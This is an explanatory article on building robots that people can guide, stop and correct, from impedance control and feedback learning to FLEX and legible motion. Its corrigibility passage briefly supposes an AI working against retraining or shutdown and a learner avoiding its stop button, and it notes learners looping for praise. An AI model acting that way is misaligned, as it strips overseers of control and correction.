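# Learning machines and robots that people can guide, stop and correct: how to build them and judge whether they reduce harm

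## What it means to guide, stop and correct a learning machine

Many machines now learn their behaviour from examples or practice instead of following steps a programmer wrote. People can still steer such a machine while it works by showing it what to do, pushing it, stopping it, taking over its controls or editing the model inside it. Researchers who study human guidance try to build machines that respond well to this steering and to find out whether it reduces the harm machines do.

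Suppose a robot arm in a kitchen is carrying a full cup of coffee from a cabinet to the table, too high and on a path that crosses an open laptop. The person beside it stops the arm, pushes it down and away from the laptop, and lets it carry on. The person would like the arm to remember this the next time it carries a cup. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) describe much the same scene in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, with a coffee mug and a person sitting nearby. They point out that the usual controllers treat the push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common scheme for robots that people touch, the arm behaves as if a spring tied it to its planned path. It gives way under the hand, but when the person lets go, it returns to the plan and carries the coffee back over the laptop.

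### How the arm comes to move as it does

A *policy* is the rule by which a machine picks its next action from what it senses. In a modern robot, the policy is usually a neural network, a very large collection of numbers set during training. The network turns camera images and joint angles into the next small movement, many times a second. The height at which the robot holds a cup, for example, results from training and not from a line of code. To change that height, someone has to change the numbers or override the network's output.

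In *imitation learning*, engineers train the policy to copy recorded human actions. Somebody steers the arm by remote control through a few hundred carries, and the training adjusts the network until its movements match the recordings. If nobody left a laptop on the counter during those sessions, the network has no example of how to handle one. In *reinforcement learning*, the arm practises, often in simulation, and the training strengthens movements that earn a higher numerical score, called the reward. If the reward accounts for spilled coffee and lost time but not electronics, a high path over a laptop doesn't lower it. Either way, the arm can be working exactly as trained when it puts the laptop at risk, so a self-test for broken parts would find no fault. Seeing the error requires a person, or something else that can assess what matters in the room.

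A *vision-language-action model* is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the table", into robot movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 is an example. Its engineers combined real demonstrations with thousands of simulated trials, which a language model generated from scenes filmed with real cameras, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026).

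*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the model of that name as Google's most capable of this type. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot running the model placed metal brackets in trays, in the order each car needed, with 96% success on working Mercedes-Benz lines in Hungary and Germany. In the laboratory, the model handled more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette.

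Parada, one of DeepMind's directors, said the remaining 4% will be hard to close, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Parada added that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and robots that can do a broad range of jobs. An arm for any household has to do a broad range of jobs, so its owner should probably expect more mistakes than there were in the factory.

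### Guidance, intervention and two easily confused pairs

*Guidance* is anything a person gives a learning machine to tell it what they want, such as a demonstration, an instruction, a rating or a label on an example. It can come long before the machine runs. In an *intervention*, a person changes what a running machine does. An *interruption* halts the machine or forces it into a fallback behaviour, such as holding the cup still. In a *takeover*, the person controls the machine for a while and then hands control back. In a *correction*, the person tells the machine what it should have done, through a push, a takeover, words or an edit to the model. The person at the counter interrupts the arm with the stop and corrects it with the push, and only the push carries information about height. Whoever watches a machine at work and may intervene is its *overseer*, even if nobody gave them the job.

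*Intelligibility* is how well the people who use a machine can tell what it will do, why, and where it is likely to fail. Publishing the model's internals does not by itself make a machine intelligible. A company could post every number in the arm's network online, and the person by the stove would be no better at guessing whether the next cup will pass over the laptop. An arm with a secret model may still be quite intelligible to someone who has lived with it for a month, if it always slows down before it swings left. Published internals can help specialists find faults, but they help the overseer only when someone turns them into a forecast the overseer can use at the counter.

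Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the product page for its robot models, claims that a robot can explain its approach while it acts and that users can redirect it without technical language. These explanations make the robot easier to understand if they match what it does next. If the robot indicates that its arm will take a low path and the arm then takes a high one, the overseer will have relaxed at the wrong moment and would have been better off with no explanation.

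*Correctability* is how reliably a machine yields to an intervention and changes its later behaviour in the way the person meant. The spring-like arm yields well but doesn't change its later behaviour, so it meets only half of this definition. AI safety researchers use a similar word, *corrigibility*, for the wider aim that an advanced AI should not resist when its makers change it, retrain it or shut it down. They worry about a system capable enough to foresee the change and work against it. Even without such foresight, the kitchen arm would be hard to correct if it had stiff motors or a learning rule that changed the wrong behaviour after a push. A far more capable system might accept every change its makers asked for but misinterpret most of them, which would make it corrigible but poorly correctable. The two subjects overlap in one respect, because even a simple learner can come to avoid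 its stop button if being stopped reduces its reward.

*Near-term harm* here means injury, damage or wrong decisions in systems already in use. Examples include a scalded hand, a ruined laptop and a loan that a decision model wrongly refused. Developers have begun to report relevant figures. With a method that checks the robot's reasoning while it moves, DeepMind's robots completed tasks safely 33% more often when obstacles were close and 43% more often when people were close, according to Infobae. Those are relative gains, and a household deciding whether to buy such a robot would need to know how often its runs are still unsafe.

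### Where the idea comes from

People have wanted to improve machines by telling them things since almost the start of AI research. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed the "advice taker", a program that people would improve by stating facts and goals to it in a formal language, without rewriting its code. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, trace a long line of work back to this proposal. Much of that work turned experts' advice into logical rules that limited what a program could learn from data.

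Researchers in user-interface design approached the problem from the user's side in the early 2000s. Crayons, a tool that Fails and Olsen built in 2003, let people draw on images to mark the regions they cared about. It trained a classifier on the marks and showed the result, and the user drew again wherever the classifier was wrong. *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* (Dudley and Kristensson, 2018) defines interactive machine learning as a loop in which a user builds and refines a model through repeated cycles of input and review. Each cycle may change the model only slightly, and the user needs no deep understanding of it. In one reviewed system, used to screen published medical evidence, the loop cut users' work by about 40%. A person who pushes the kitchen arm, watches the next carry and pushes again is following the same loop.

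By 2019, software could automatically search many kinds of model for one that fitted a dataset. Gil, Honaker and colleagues (2019), in *Towards human-guided machine learning*, proposed that users direct this search with knowledge that the data do not contain. To find out what users would need to ask for, they went through two published studies, one in neuroscience and one in political science, and worked out how the scientists would have run each search.

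Natarajan and colleagues distinguish these approaches partly by who controls the learning. In *active learning*, the system controls it by selecting the cases on which it is least certain and asking a person to label them. An arm built this way would pause at an unfamiliar height and ask for a yes or a no. In *interactive learning*, the person and the system share control, as they do in Crayons. In *machine teaching*, the person decides what to teach and in what order, much as a programmer breaks a job into parts. The lessons might start with an empty cup over a bare counter and work up to a full cup with the laptop in place. Machine teaching also borrows version control from programming, so an owner who taught the arm a bad habit could restore an earlier version.

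Systems also differ in who makes the final decision, and Natarajan and colleagues think researchers often confuse the two kinds. They call a video recommender "human in the loop" because it decides what to show and people's feedback only influences it. They use "AI in the loop" for systems where a person decides, such as a program that reminds a physician that the patient about to receive oral steroids has diabetes. Accuracy is a good measure of the recommender but a poor one of the reminder, because the patient's health depends on what the physician does with the reminder. The kitchen arm doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the policy chooses every movement until the person objects, and from then on the person is supposed to make the final decision. A score for the policy alone would leave out everything that happens after the objection.

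### The chain from an error to less harm

The case for guiding machines in this way depends on a chain of five links:

1. The person notices the error.
2. The person acts in time.
3. The machine yields.
4. The machine learns the right lesson.
5. Intervening does less harm than it prevents.

Noticing, acting and yielding settle whether this cup ends up on this laptop, and their success rates multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that the person notices 80% of the arm's harmful errors and acts in time on 90% of the errors they notice, and that the arm yields in 99% of the cases where they act in time. Then

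0.80 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.71

and 29% of harmful errors get through, although none of the three figures looks alarming by itself. Out of 1,000 harmful errors the losses fall like this:

| Link | Success rate | Errors still on the way to being caught | Errors that get through here |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person notices | 0.80 | 800 | 200 |
| The person acts in time | 0.90 | 720 | 80 |
| The machine yields | 0.99 | 713 | 7 |

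With these figures, a perfect stop mechanism would save seven more laptops in a thousand, while raising the noticing rate from 0.80 to 0.90 would save 89 more.

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. The 0.90 is the share of noticed errors on which the person acted in time, and the 0.99 is the share of those on which the machine yielded. In symbols, the product is P(notice) × P(act in time | notice) × P(yield | notice and act in time). Rates from separate tests may therefore not be valid to multiply together. Laboratory volunteers who are warned before each error will react quickly, but people in a kitchen often notice errors late and have less time left to act. An engineer who tests the stop on a slow arm with an empty gripper will get a better figure than the owner will with a fast arm and a full cup.

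Whether a command takes effect in time also depends on its route. UA.News reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which delays its handling of commands. That delay would affect a spoken command such as "lower, please" but not a button wired directly to the motors.

A change in the machine can also change the human rates. Suppose the arm makes four harmful errors in every 100 carries. At the rates above, about 1.1 of them get through. Now suppose that better training halves the errors to two, but the person, who so seldom sees one, starts to look at their phone and notices only half. The share that gets through rises to 1 − (0.50 × 0.90 × 0.99), or 55%, so about 1.1 errors still get through. The improved arm would do about as much damage as the old one. Only experiments with people can show whether attention falls that far.

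What the arm learns affects later carries. If it learns the right lesson, it stops making the error and nobody has to catch it. If it learns nothing, the chance of avoiding an accident stays at 71% each morning, and the chance of avoiding one for five mornings is 0.71⁵, or about 18%.

Learning the wrong lesson from a correction can be worse than learning nothing. The push might mean "carry cups lower", "carry cups lower over electronics" or "keep away from that end of the counter", and working out which one the person meant is a research problem. A push meant to lower the cup may also tilt it by accident, and if the arm treats the tilt as intended, it learns to tilt cups and spill them.

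Silence is just as hard to interpret. Dudley and Kristensson warn that an example that a user leaves out of a category is not necessarily a counterexample. Yet ReGroup, a tool they describe for sorting social network contacts, treats a skipped name as an implied no. A robot arm that also treated inaction as feedback would count every time it carried something without being pushed as approval, even when the person was out of the room.

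Intervening can also cause harm. An arm that stops suddenly can throw hot coffee forward, and a person who reaches in to push it can get hurt. If one stop in twenty scalds somebody, stopping the arm for the 713 errors that the person caught would cause about 36 scalds. If the person also stopped the arm just as often when nothing was wrong, the number of scalds would double without saving any more laptops. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh scalds against saved laptops.

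## Choosing the form of guidance and working out what it means

The person who pushes the kitchen arm down and away from the laptop knows why, but the arm's software has only a record of forces at the joints. From that record it has to infer what the person wanted, which could concern cups, heights or laptops. How accurately it infers this depends on the form of the guidance and on what the software assumes about the person who gave it.

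### What each form of guidance carries

An owner who wants the arm to carry cups lower can demonstrate this by leading it by hand through a whole carry. They can also press a "good" or "bad" button while it moves, watch two carries and pick the better one, push the arm partway through a carry, or say "lower, please".

| Form | What it tells the machine | What it costs the person | What it cannot express |
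|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One acceptable way to do the whole task | Time, and enough skill to do the task through the robot's body | Why this way is good, and which details matter |
| Good or bad signal | Whether the last moment of behaviour was acceptable | A button press, but constant attention | What the machine should have done instead |
| Ranking | Which of two attempts was better | Watching both attempts to the end | Which part decided it, and whether both were bad |
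| Push | A better direction at one point on the path | Effort, and a hand on a moving arm | The reason, and which of its effects were accidents |
| Words | Which thing in the room matters, and sometimes why | A sentence | Exact amounts, such as how low or how far |

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2024) expect people to mix these forms of guidance as a robot improves. In their example, a factory worker guides a robot arm through attaching a chair leg, pushes the arm when it later holds the leg at the wrong angle, and ranks its attempts once they are nearly right.

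A demonstration gives the machine the most data but leaves the person's reason as unclear as a push does. An owner who leads the arm low and around the laptop may be protecting the laptop or just keeping the cup low in case it slips. Demonstrations in other rooms would show which reason is right, but each one takes time. A takeover works much like a short demonstration that starts where the machine went wrong.

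Picking the better of two carries gives the arm at most one bit of information. Suppose one carry was high and level, the other was low and tilted, and the owner picks the low one. The arm's software can infer that the difference in height mattered more to this person than the difference in tilt, but it can't determine whether tilt matters at all. The owner also had to watch a carry that might have spilled the coffee to provide this information, unless both carries were simulated.

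### Good and bad signals

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had people train a program to play Tetris using only positive and negative signals. By its third game the program cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times faster than the best programs that practised alone. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, give two reasons to teach this way. A beginner who can't control a machine such as a simulated helicopter can still tell a good flight from a bad one. And a trainer sometimes sees that a machine has done badly but doesn't know why, so can't give it advice.

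TAMER builds a model of the trainer's approval. Whenever the trainer sends a signal, the software adjusts the model to shrink the difference between the predicted signal and the actual one. The machine then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't add up future approval, as ordinary reinforcement learning would, because an attentive trainer has already considered an action's consequences when judging it. If the trainer sends no signal, the model doesn't change, since the trainer may have looked away or left.

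*Deep TAMER* (2017), a later version of TAMER for games with far more complex screens, gives some support to the idea that judging is easier than doing. Nine people each played two games of Atari bowling, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained a program for fifteen. All nine programs ended up matching or beating their trainer's average score.

TAMER relies on people giving the same verdict on the same action, regardless of how the machine usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones. Online participants first watched two rounds in which the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on their group. All groups then saw the same third round, in which the dog took a safe detour. Feedback ranged from −50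 for punishment to +50 for praise and treats. The first step of the third round earned an average of +9.8 from people who had seen the dog behave badly, −18.3 from those who had seen it behave acceptably and −10.8 from those who had seen it behave well.

People were apparently rating improvement. A program that treats their ratings as fixed judgements of a behaviour can go wrong once a satisfied trainer stops praising it. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a robot running TAMER that unlearned a behaviour for this reason. A program that treats praise as a reward to collect may instead learn a loop that keeps bringing praise, such as stepping towards the goal and back again.

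Their own method, COACH, treats each signal as an estimate of an action's *advantage*, meaning how much better the action is than what the machine usually does in that situation. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 5 and the shortest safe route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 5 − 0 = 5 for a dog that usually crosses the green squares, but 5 − 10 = −5 for one that usually takes the shortest safe route. COACH makes the detour more likely for the first dog and less likely for the second. As a dog settles on the best route, that route's advantage falls to zero, so the trainer can stop praising the dog without undoing what it has learned.

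People also take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react. MacGlashan and colleagues taught five behaviours to a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it would make 6 to 24 decisions before a signal arrived. COACH credits the signal to a decision a fixed number of steps back and spreads part of it over earlier ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to Minecraft, where a program learned from raw pixels and a trainer's signals.

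The button's main limit still applies to the kitchen arm. Pressing "bad" while the cup is over the laptop rules out only one movement of a seven-jointed arm, which leaves a vast number of others to try, some of them worse.

### From what people do to what they want

With demonstrations, rankings and pushes, the software has to work backwards from what a person did to what they wanted. Most methods do this by assuming that people choose better options more often, though not always:

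P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all options

The value is how good an option is for the person, and β (beta) measures how reliably they choose well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. Researchers call such a person *noisily rational* and the formula a Boltzmann model.

Suppose a low path is worth 1 to the owner and a high path 0. With β = 1, the owner picks the low path with probability 2.72 ÷ (2.72 + 1), or 73%. With β = 3, the figure is 95%. The arm's software can use Bayes' rule to work backwards from a choice to the owner's preference. If it starts with even odds on whether the owner prefers low or high paths, one choice of a low path raises the probability of "low" to 73% with β = 1 and to 95% with β = 3. With β = 1, it would take three such choices in a row to reach 95%. Setting β too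 high therefore lets one slip of the hand change the arm's goals, while setting it too low makes the owner repeat each choice many times.

The formula extends to demonstrations if the options are all the paths the arm could take, but it can fail there when people's idea of a good path differs from the software's. For *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues asked 12 people to show an arm how to keep a cup close to the table. Their software added up the cup's height at every point, so the path it rated best dropped straight to the table and slid along just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looks more natural. The software treated these as poor attempts and couldn't identify the goal clearly from a single demonstration, although all 12 together did point to it.

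Pooling helps less when the errors are all in the same direction. If the owner's grip tilts the cup on each push, ten pushes count as ten pieces of evidence that the owner wants it tilted. The formula also can't identify the person's real goal if it is missing from the list of candidates. Bayes' rule divides all the belief among the listed goals, so a wrong one can end up with most of it.

### What the arm learns from a push

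Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, worked out how a robot arm can learn from a person's push in time to finish the same carry correctly. The arm scores possible paths using a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties such as the cup's height above the table, its tilt and the length of the path. It plans the path with the lowest score. Designers choose the features in advance, and the arm learns the weights.

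When somebody pushes, the software bends the planned path as if it were an elastic band. Both ends stay where they are, the point under the hand moves most, and the neighbouring points follow. The software takes the bent path as its estimate of what the person wanted, compares its features with those of the planned path, and changes the weights:

new weights = old weights − rate × (features of corrected path − features of planned path)

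If the push reduced a feature, the weight on that feature goes up, so the arm will avoid it more in future. The arm then plans the whole path again with the new weights. (Bajcsy and colleagues score paths by reward instead of cost, so their version has a plus sign.)

The rule follows from the noisily rational model. The software treats the bent path as the person's nearly best choice, after subtracting a penalty for straying from the plan. The penalty represents the effort of pushing. The software also has a prior belief about the weights, a bell curve centred on the ones it started with. The rule produces the most probable weights given the bent path and this prior. Its rate is the variance of the bell curve, so a high rate means that earlier lessons count for little.

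Take a rate of 1, with weights of 1.0 on height and 0.2 on tilt. The planned path scores 0.8 for height and 0.3 for tilt. The owner pushes the arm down, and the wrist turns a little under their hand, so the corrected path scores 0.3 for height and 0.5 for tilt. Then

height: 1.0 − (0.3 − 0.8) = 1.5

tilt: 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.0

Suppose also that the low path is longer, which adds a fixed 0.6 to its cost. Before the push, the high path had a cost of 0.86 and the low one 1.00, so the arm took the high path. After the push, the costs are 1.20 and 1.05, so the arm takes the low path, as the owner wanted. But tilt now has no weight, so tipping the cup on its side adds nothing to the cost. The owner has unintentionally taught the arm to ignore spills, which researchers call *unintended learning*.

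This problem couldn't arise in the first user study of the method, because each task had only one feature to learn besides path length. Bajcsy and colleagues had 10 people, all with technical backgrounds, correct a seven-jointed arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. Each person used both the learning arm and an arm under ordinary impedance control. People pushed the learning arm with significantly less total force and for less time, and its paths came closer to the target. On seven-point scales, they rated it 5.1 for understanding what they wanted, against 1.7 for the ordinary arm, and 5.1 for needing little correction, against 1.25.

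People did not find the learning arm easier to predict than the ordinary one. When asked whether it was easy to anticipate how the robot would respond to corrections, they rated the ordinary arm 4.9 and the learning arm 4.7. One participant said that after a hard enough push, the arm sometimes seemed to switch into another mode and then behave correctly. An arm that replans its whole path after a touch may be easier to correct without being easier to understand.

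### Learning one thing from one push

Losey and colleagues address unintended learning by assuming that a person means to change only one feature with each push. Their software first puts all the features on the same scale. It then picks the feature that the push changed most and updates only that weight. In the example, height changed by 0.5 and tilt by 0.2:

| | Weight on height | Weight on tilt |
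|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| After updating both features | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| After updating only height | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The arm still carries the cup low and avoids tilting it. The owner can correct the tilt with another push a moment later, because the restriction applies to each push and not to the whole carry.

The software guesses that the person meant to correct whichever feature changed most, and that guess can be wrong. If the wrist had turned so far that tilt rose by 0.6 while height fell by 0.5, the software would have updated only the weight on tilt, lowering it to −0.4. The arm would then have favoured tilted cups and learned nothing about height.

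Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules with a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average when it learned from every feature, and 3.56 when it learned from one at a time. Much of the extra correction went into undoing what the robot had learned from the unintended pull. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two rules did equally well.

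The results with real people were more mixed. Twelve participants taught an arm to carry a cup lower in one task, and to carry it lower and hold it upright in another. When the weights on both height and angle started out wrong, learning one feature at a time produced clearly better final weights than the other rule did. When only the height weight was wrong, learning one at a time protected the angle weight but learned the height weight less accurately. In both tasks it moved weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants reported less need to undo earlier corrections. But they didn't push for less time or with less force, and the arm's actual paths were about equally good overall under both rules.

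These studies also gave participants a lot of help. The experimenters showed them the path they should teach, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted. The arm had only two or three features, all easy to understand. A home robot would need many more, so a single push would accidentally change more of them.

### Corrections that no feature can explain

Sometimes the person's reason for pushing isn't among the robot's features. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a woman pushes a robot away because it comes too close to her. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, only one for its distance from the table. Her push also changes its distance from the table, so a robot using the ordinary rule learns something about the table that she didn't mean to teach it. Updating one feature at a time wouldn't help, since the only feature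 it could update is the wrong one.

In the 2020 paper, the software trusts such pushes less. Bobu and colleagues assume that people push efficiently, so someone who wants the cup lower will press down with little more force than needed. If they push hard sideways and the cup sinks slightly, they probably weren't trying to lower it. The software computes the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount, and estimates β from the difference between the square of the actual force and the square of the smallest one. For a push of strength 5 where 4.9 would have been enough, the difference is 25 − 24.01 = 0.99. If a strength of 1 would have been enough, the difference is 24, and the estimate of β is about 24 times lower.

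Bobu and colleagues worked out how β relates to the chance that a push concerns a feature the robot has, using recorded pushes whose purpose they knew. The software then multiplies the change in the weights by roughly that chance. Suppose a sideways push accidentally lowers the cup's height score by 0.5. The ordinary rule would raise the weight on height from 1.0 to 1.5. If the software estimates only a 10% chance that the push was about height, the weight rises to about 1.05.

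They tested this with 12 people on the same kind of arm. When the arm had the relevant feature, trusting pushes by degrees did no worse than trusting them fully. When it lacked the feature, trusting by degrees left the arm significantly closer to the right behaviour, and participants noticed less unintended learning. Participants did not rate the arm any higher for understanding what they wanted or for doing the task their way, which makes sense, because it avoided learning something false but still could not learn what they were trying to teach. The method would probably also discount a clumsy push about a feature the arm does have, which could be a burden for an owner with unsteady hands.

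It can also miss the problem when two features tend to change together. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to show the arm how to keep a cup away from their bodies. The software again had no feature for distance from a person, but some of the demonstrated paths also happened to avoid a laptop. From one of those paths, it inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Paths that did not avoid the laptop correctly produced low confidence, so varied guidance can expose the mistake, though an owner who always stands in the same place may never provide it.

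Mehta and Losey replace a fixed list of features with a neural network, which can represent goals that no designer listed. They train it to score a person's demonstration or correction above slightly altered versions of the same movement, and to follow the person's rankings. In simulations and a user study, robots learned tasks more accurately this way than with the comparison methods, especially when the task was new to the robot. The method doesn't settle which parts of a push were deliberate. If a push accidentally tilts a cup, the tilt is part of the corrected path, and the network is trained to score that path above altered versions that keep the cup level.

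### What the moment of a correction reveals

The methods so far use where and how a person pushes the robot, but not when. The timing is also informative, because people step in in response to what they have just seen. If someone grabs the arm just as it leaves the blue hole on a puzzle board, the timing suggests that they want it to go to the blue hole, even before they move their hand.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people. Each person spent an hour supervising a robot arm as it tried 64 times to put a shape into a hole of the matching colour. The arm followed prepared paths, some of which led slightly off target or to the wrong hole, but the participants believed it was learning from them.

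Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict when a person would step in, given the arm's path and the hole the person had in mind. They then used Bayes' rule to estimate the hole from when the person stepped in. They combined this estimate with where the person took hold of the gripper and which way the person first moved it. For corrections that began in the first 90% of the path, the combined estimate was closer to the true goal than timing or position alone. When they included corrections from the last 10%, position alone did better, because people were often holding the gripper near the hole by then. Timing also added nothing when the software could wait to see where the person let go.

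The gain is therefore in speed. A robot that could infer the goal from the first touch might help complete the movement, so the person would spend less time with a hand on a moving machine. Wang and colleagues have so far tested this only on recorded data.

Their work also bears on the noisily rational model, whose standard Boltzmann measure is the efficiency of the path. A predictor that used seven properties of the arm's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the goal, forecast interventions better than one that used path efficiency alone. In earlier work from the same study, they had found that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. An early push may therefore mean that the error is serious or just that the robot's intentions are easy to read, so software that estimates the severity of an error from the timing of the push could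 be wrong.

### Correcting the features in words

Words can name a feature that the robot lacks. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that uses a language model to edit a robot's list of features. If the owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX makes up to three kinds of edit, in this order:

1. It adds a feature for distance from the laptop, if none exists, and writes the code that measures it.
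2. It generalises the feature to cover other electronics, such as a phone.
3. It masks, or switches off, features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

Demonstrations then set the weights. This division of labour uses words for what matters and movements for how much it matters.

The researchers compared FLEX with a system that only adds features, a system that only removes features from a very long starting list, and a single request to the language model for a complete new list. They scored the resulting paths from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). In simulated navigation tasks that called for all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99, the adding system 0.69, the removing system 0.83 and the single request 0.78. All four used GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, so a current model might do better with the single request.

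In a second simulated test, a robot arm received five corrections, and the objects on the table changed between corrections. The arm carried coffee near electronics, a lit candle near paper, or a bowling ball near glass. FLEX learned the right goal after one or two corrections and kept it. The other systems got worse with more corrections because they picked up features unrelated to the goal.

Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, then typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the adding system for doing the task well, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. They rated it significantly higher than the removing system only for understanding their intent, and did not find it significantly easier to use than either system. Participants watched the arm in simulation because some of the rival systems moved it erratically.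 The researchers later trained a real arm on the typed corrections and experts' demonstrations, but nobody has yet used FLEX to correct a physical robot while it worked.

Every participant had to teach a preference that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. A language model suits such preferences because it can fill in the common reason behind a short sentence. The developers expect this to fail for personal or unusual wishes. If an owner wants cups kept away from one shelf for reasons of their own, FLEX might extend the rule to all shelves. Masking is also risky. If the language model wrongly marks tilt as irrelevant, the arm stops avoiding spills, just as it would with the weight of 0.0 in the earlier example.

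FLEX also can't use words about amounts. If the owner says "stay even further away from the laptop", the right feature is already on the list and only its weight should change, but FLEX doesn't use language to change weights. The owner would have to demonstrate the distance they want.

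## Showing people what the machine is about to do

A person can save the laptop only if they see early enough that the cup is heading for it. Knowing the arm's next movement lets them decide whether to stop it now. Knowing the goal it has inferred lets them catch a misunderstanding of the job, even while its movements still look harmless. Knowing where it is uncertain lets them decide when to watch closely and what to teach. They need each kind of information because one can be clear when another isn't. For example, they may see that the arm is heading for the table but not that its path crosses the laptop.

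Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask. The largest group of questions, 21.4%, was about details of what the robot was doing. People apparently want to know how a robot will act more than why it acted. They rated questions about how it would handle difficult situations and how it made sure it was acting correctly as most important. Questions about why it had done something ranked second from last, although most research on explainable robots concentrates on them.

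### Movement that gives away the goal

The simplest way for a robot to show what it is about to do is through its movement. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

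Suppose a cup and a glass stand side by side at the far end of the counter, and the arm reaches for the cup. A straight reach is predictable, but for most of the way the arm could just as well be heading for the glass. If the arm swings out on the cup's side, the movement is less predictable, but a person watching can soon tell that it isn't going for the glass.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model the observer as someone who expects the robot to move efficiently. In simplified form, and with no prior reason to favour one goal,

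P(goal | movement so far) = exp(−detour for that goal) ÷ the sum of exp(−detour) over all goals

The detour for each goal is the cost of the whole trip, if the robot were heading there, minus the lowest possible cost of getting there. The formula is much the same as in the noisily rational model, except that the person now infers the machine's goal from its behaviour. Suppose that partway through a straight reach the detour is 0 for the cup and 0.1 for the glass. The observer then gives the cup a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.90), or about 53%. If the arm swings wide, the detours might be 0.3 and 1.8, and the probability rises to 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.17), or about 82%.

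Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction on 432 people, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human hand. Some stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and correctness, legible movements averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged about 2.5. The effect was statistically significant but small.

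Other participants rated how well each movement matched what they had expected. The straight reach was rated higher for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, each described a different path. One thought that its big hand would knock over the other object. Designing a robot to move as people expect therefore requires information about what each observer expects.

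In a second experiment, with 297 people, wider swings made the robot's goal clearer only up to a point. In a follow-up with 90 people, the widest swing lowered their confidence and led more of them to suspect that the robot was reaching for neither object. The planner can also bring the robot closer to an obstacle than people expect, if that makes the goal clearer. In the kitchen, the swing that shows whether the robot is reaching for the cup or the glass might take the arm over the laptop.

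### Revealing a guess about the user

In *shared control*, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while software guesses their goal and helps them reach it. People with motor impairments can use these arms for everyday tasks. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the arm moves in much the same way towards either one, so the user can't tell whether it is safe to let go of the joystick.

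In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) designed the helping movements to show which goal the software has inferred. At each moment, the software scores possible movements by their progress towards that goal, plus a bonus for clarity. The bonus is large if a person heading for that goal would be much more likely to move that way than a person heading for the goal most easily confused with it.

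Twenty people steered a dot across a screen of 800 by 600 pixels towards one of two targets, which were 30 pixels apart horizontally and 20 vertically. Halfway through each trial the program paused and asked which target the software had inferred. There were 100 trials at each level of clarity:

| | No clarity bonus | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly named the inferred target | 54 | 96 | 99 |
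| Thought the software had understood them | 38 | 96 | 99 |
| Intuitiveness, out of 10 | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration, out of 10 | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With two targets to choose from, 54 correct answers are hardly better than guessing. The medium level brought nearly all the benefit. Some participants found the high level too assertive and preferred the medium one, even though its movements were slightly less clear.

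Fifteen people then used a real six-jointed arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. Legible help reduced their joystick effort by 27% and lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. The researchers didn't pause the real arm to ask participants about its goal, because stopping it midway could have put them at risk, so the figures of 96 and 99 come only from the on-screen test.

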